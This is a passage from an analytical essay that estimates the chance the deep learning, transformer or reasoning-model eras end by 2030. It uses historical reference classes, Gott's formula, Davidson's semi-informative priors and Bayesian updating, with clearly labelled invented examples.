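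This comparison doesn't account well for deep learning's breadth. Hidden Markov models led in speech recognition and hand-designed features led in image recognition, but deep learning leads in both, as well as in translation and games. A rival that beat it at one task would not displace it from the others. The comparison also has few independent cases, since deep learning ended three of the four earlier leads.

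The integrated circuit is a better match in how broadly the technology is defined and how much research effort it requires. Chip makers kept building whole circuits on one piece of silicon while they replaced the transistors and the methods of making them. AI developers have likewise kept deep networks while changing their design and training. Burg and Ausubel note that each new burst of chip improvement required exponentially growing investment in research, which is also true of recent AI.

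Many people who doubt that scaling is enough still treat deep learning as this kind of platform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "paradigm shift advocates", who consider deep learning's foundations sound but think major advances beyond scaling will be needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Gary Marcus is at the sceptical end of this group because he also doubts how far deep learning itself can go.

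However, the integrated circuit is the longest-lived of Kurzweil's five computing technologies. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors were also platforms, and they led for only 5 to 11 years, so a fair estimate has to include them. The comparison with deep learning would look wrong if a leading AI system got most of its abilities from something other than trained deep networks.

The broadest comparison is with economy-wide technologies. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can spread through the whole economy. Perez places AI within the information revolution that began in 1971. Such revolutions have lasted for decades, but each contained many shorter-lived techniques. The information revolution has already outlasted expert systems, and it could outlast deep learning if another method took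 over the same uses. Its lifetime is therefore better evidence about how long AI will matter to the economy than about how long deep networks will lead the field.

Overall, the platform comparison fits deep learning best. Its main weakness is that it rests on five cases, one of them unfinished.

### The transformer as a platform or a design

Developers added human feedback and reasoning training to the transformer without replacing it, which suggests that the transformer is a platform in its own right. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides AI's history this way, ending one era at AlexNet and the next at the transformer in 2017, and treating everything since as a single era.

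The transformer could stay in use long after the gains it made possible run out, as the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor has. That transistor was a new design within an existing platform when General Microelectronics commercialised it in 1964. Burg and Ausubel tentatively credit it with starting the second wave of improvement they identify in chips, and describe it as the foundation of all later transistor technology. The wave ended within about a decade, but the design is still in use more than 60 years later.

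The transformer may also count as one generation of design within deep learning. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, led image recognition after AlexNet, and long short-term memory networks briefly led translation. Both lost ground to transformers while deep learning continued. If hybrid models keep replacing parts of the attention mechanism until little is left, historians may see the transformer as another step in the same series.

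The timing of progress fits this view only loosely. If the transformer had followed the typical chip wave, with six years of growth and then a three-year pause, it would have levelled off between mid-2023 and mid-2026. The best models did improve slowly for 14 months from March 2023, but progress then sped up. One could argue that reasoning training started a new wave unusually early, which would explain the timing but make the comparison hard to disprove.

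### Reasoning models as an era or a wave

The best evidence that reasoning models began a new era is that they have improved more than twice as fast as earlier models on Epoch AI's index. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts training a large base model, training it further and spending extra computing power on each answer as one paradigm. Baciak and colleagues also place reasoning models inside the transformer era, as the latest of four "epochs".

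Chip waves are a closer comparison, because each one seems to have come from a new technique applied to the same platform. If reasoning training grew for the typical six years, it would level off around autumn 2030. It may level off sooner, though, because it spread faster than new chip techniques can. A new chip process needs new factory equipment, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival reasoning model in January 2025, four months after o1-preview.

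The epochs used by Baciak and colleagues are much shorter than chip waves. The three completed epochs ended with GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024, and lasted about 3, 2.4 and 1.8 years. These endpoints are different kinds of event, since ChatGPT's launch was a more commercial than technical breakthrough. Each epoch ended because the field's attention shifted to a new development, not because progress stopped, and the earlier methods stayed in use.

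### The chance of an end by the close of 2030

The table estimates the chance of an end within four years of December 2026 in two ways. One is the earlier method of counting how many of the cases that outlasted the era's present age ended within four more years. The other uses the average rate of endings in the class. If a class has had d endings in a total of Y years, including the years of unfinished cases, the chance of an end within four years is

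1 − e^(−4d/Y)

AI techniques had four endings in 57 years, which gives an estimate of 24%. This method uses every case, but it assumes that a technique's risk of ending doesn't change with its age.

| Era | Compared with | Average completed lifetime | Present age | Ended within four more years | Chance at the average rate | Kind of end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | AI techniques | 14 years | 14 years | 0 of 1 | 24% | Mostly displacement |
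| Deep learning | Computing platforms | 19.5 years | 14 years | 0 of 2 | 10% | Displacement |
| Deep learning, as a new revolution | Economic revolutions | 50 years | 14 years | 0 of 5 | 6% | Stagnation with a successor in view |
| Deep learning, as part of the information revolution | Economic revolutions | 50 years | 55 years | 1 of 2 | 6% | Stagnation with a successor in view |
| Transformer | Computing platforms | 19.5 years | 9.5 years | 2 of 4 | 10% | Displacement |
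| Transformer | Chip waves | 8.4 years | 9.5 years | 1 of 1 | 35% | Stall |
| Reasoning models | AI techniques | 14 years | 2.25 years | 0 of 4 | 24% | Mostly displacement |
| Reasoning models | Chip waves | 8.4 years | 2.25 years | 1 of 5 | 35% | Stall |
| Reasoning models | Epochs of the transformer era | 2.4 years | 2.25 years | 2 of 2 | 81% | Displacement |

Changing only the class raises the average-rate estimate from 6% to 24% for deep learning, from 10% to 35% for transformers and from 24% to 81% for reasoning models. By comparison, dating deep learning from 2010 instead of 2012 changed the Gott's formula estimate by two percentage points.

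In the two rows for economic revolutions, the result depends heavily on whether deep learning is classed as a new revolution or as part of the information revolution. If it is new, it is 14 years old, and none of the five earlier revolutions (0%) ended at a similar age. If it is part of the information revolution, the relevant age is 55, and one of the two revolutions that lasted longer than that (50%) ended within the next four years.

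Small samples add more uncertainty than the choice of class. The AI-technique estimate rests on only four endings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 51%, which is wider than the gap between the estimates from the different classes deep learning could belong to. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the four endings as independent.

A forecaster can avoid relying on a single class by giving each one a weight. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did something similar to estimate when AGI might arrive. He gave several models starting weights, then reduced the weights of those that had assigned a higher chance to AGI arriving by then.

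The same method can be applied to deep learning, which has lasted 14 years. At the average rate of ending for each class, an AI technique had a 37% chance of lasting that long, a computing platform 68% and an economic revolution 80%. If the three classes start with equal weights, the update changes them to 20%, 37% and 43%. This lowers the combined chance that the era ends by the close of 2030 from 14% to 11%. The update probably gives revolutions too much weight, since historians include only those that succeeded.

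The combined figure also mixes displacement with stalling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly suggests that decision-makers may learn more from the different models of technological change behind expert forecasts than from averaging the forecasts.

### Growing effort and shorter lifetimes

A year now contains far more research than it did in 2012. This pushes the estimates towards an earlier end, because researchers may use up deep learning's easier improvements or find a successor sooner. In Davidson's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He was forecasting when AGI would arrive, not when an era would end, but faster-growing inputs have a similar effect.

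The size of the adjustment depends on the unit used to measure the era's length. Suppose the total work ever done on deep learning doubles every five years (an invented figure). Applying Gott's formula to work instead of time then cuts the median remaining life from 14 years to five and raises the chance of an end within four years from 22% to 43%. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, reached a similar result for AGI by assuming that the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially. A randomly chosen person would then typically be one doubling away from the end.

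But Davidson counted percentage increases in effort rather than raw totals. Training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010, so deep learning has been through about 28 doublings and, at that rate, would go through eight more by the end of 2030. Counting doublings instead of years therefore gives the same estimate, 22%.

Some of the extra effort may also need to be discounted, because research productivity appears to be falling. Fisher and Severini cite work by economists suggesting that it halves roughly every 13 years across the economy. If that applied to AI, the useful total in the invented example would double only about every eight years, and the chance of an end would be 29% instead of 43%.

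If technology lifetimes are shortening, we should also expect the deep learning era to end sooner. Lu and colleagues write that "the cycle is compressing", and they see a similar cycle of growth and exhaustion after two major advances in structural biology. But their evidence comes from the words used in papers rather than from measures of capability.

Kurzweil claims more broadly that successive technologies form a cascade of ever steeper S-curves. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that the whole cascade will eventually level off too, and Kurzweil says they disagree only about when. Modis has predicted a ceiling too early. In 2005 he used an S-curve to suggest that the share of people using the internet would settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the US share at about 92% and still rising.

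The measurements offer little support for the idea that technology lifetimes are steadily getting shorter. The six chip waves took 6.1, 5.5, 7.5, 5.3, 4.9 and 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of their growth, so the last was the slowest. The AI eras listed by Baciak and colleagues lasted 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, and the current one has already run for more than nine years.

If lifetimes had nonetheless halved, the AI-technique estimate would rise from 24% to 43%. Combining this adjustment with the one for effort could count the same effect twice, because growing effort may be the reason lifetimes shorten.

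### Adding direct evidence

A lifetime estimate is a starting point, which a forecaster can revise with evidence about deep learning itself. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying odds:

new odds of a stall = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a stall is near / chance of the evidence if not)

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 25% chance that deep learning will stall by the end of 2030, or odds of 1 to 3. New results show continued progress, and the forecaster judges these results three times as likely if no stall is near. The odds become 1 to 9, or 10%. The forecaster then learns that companies are approaching limits on power, chips or data, and judges this news twice as likely if a stall is near. The odds become 2 to 9, or 18%.

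The ratio of three probably gives continued progress too much weight as evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that scaling laws have held while model size grew a millionfold, but that they are observed regularities and could break down at larger scales. Progress might therefore look normal until shortly before a stall. Suppose the 25% chance of a stall is spread evenly over four years, and only a stall in the first year would already be visible. Continued progress would then be only a third more likely if no stall is near than if one is, so it would lower the estimate to 20% instead of 10%. The news about limits would raise it to 33%.

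Continued progress is even weaker evidence against displacement, because a better method can take over while the old one is still improving. *From AGI to ASI* adds that people may recognise a new paradigm only once someone has scaled it up, which takes a lot of work and investment. A forecaster who starts with a 25% chance of displacement may have little reason to lower it when the latest transformer does well. Tests in which a rival method beats transformers trained with the same computing power would be far more informative.

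### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both depend heavily on programming tasks, so a training method that improves coding will raise both. Applying a ratio of three for the first measure lowers the chance of a stall from 25% to 10%. Applying the same ratio for the second, as if the two were independent, would lower it to under 4%, but if the second measure added nothing, the chance would stay at 10%.

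Progress and input limits are also connected, because companies have improved their models partly by buying more chips, which brings them closer to the limits on chips and power. A forecaster should therefore judge how likely the news about limits is given that progress has continued. If heavy spending were hiding a fall in returns, progress and approaching limits would often appear together before a stall. The second ratio might then be three instead of two, which would return the estimate to 25%.

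The historical estimate can also already include some of the new evidence. Any estimate based on deep learning's age accounts for its 14 years of survival, so adding its past successes as new evidence would count them twice. The same applies to the amount of recent research effort if the forecaster has already adjusted for it.

### When to set the historical estimate aside

When the evidence is weak, the forecast depends heavily on the starting estimate. The ratios in the example lower the 25% estimate to 18%, and the 6% estimate from economic revolutions to 4%. With strong evidence, the choice of which class of past technologies to use would hardly affect the forecast. If several companies published full records showing that much larger training runs had brought almost no improvement, those results might be a hundred times more likely if a stall were near than if it were not. They would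 raise the 25% estimate to 97% and the 6% estimate to 86%.

Direct evidence about deep learning can replace the historical estimate only if both concern the same kind of end. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model had improved as scaling laws predicted. So even if more training compute still reduces prediction errors, a larger model may not be useful enough to justify its cost.

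The balance also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For the next year or two, recent results and the chips and data centres already on order are better guides than the lifetimes of relays or railways. Past lifetimes deserve more weight in a forecast for the mid-2030s, because by then progress may depend on a successor to deep learning. *From AGI to ASI* calls forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous" because nobody knows how much energy, computing power or data the new paradigm would require.
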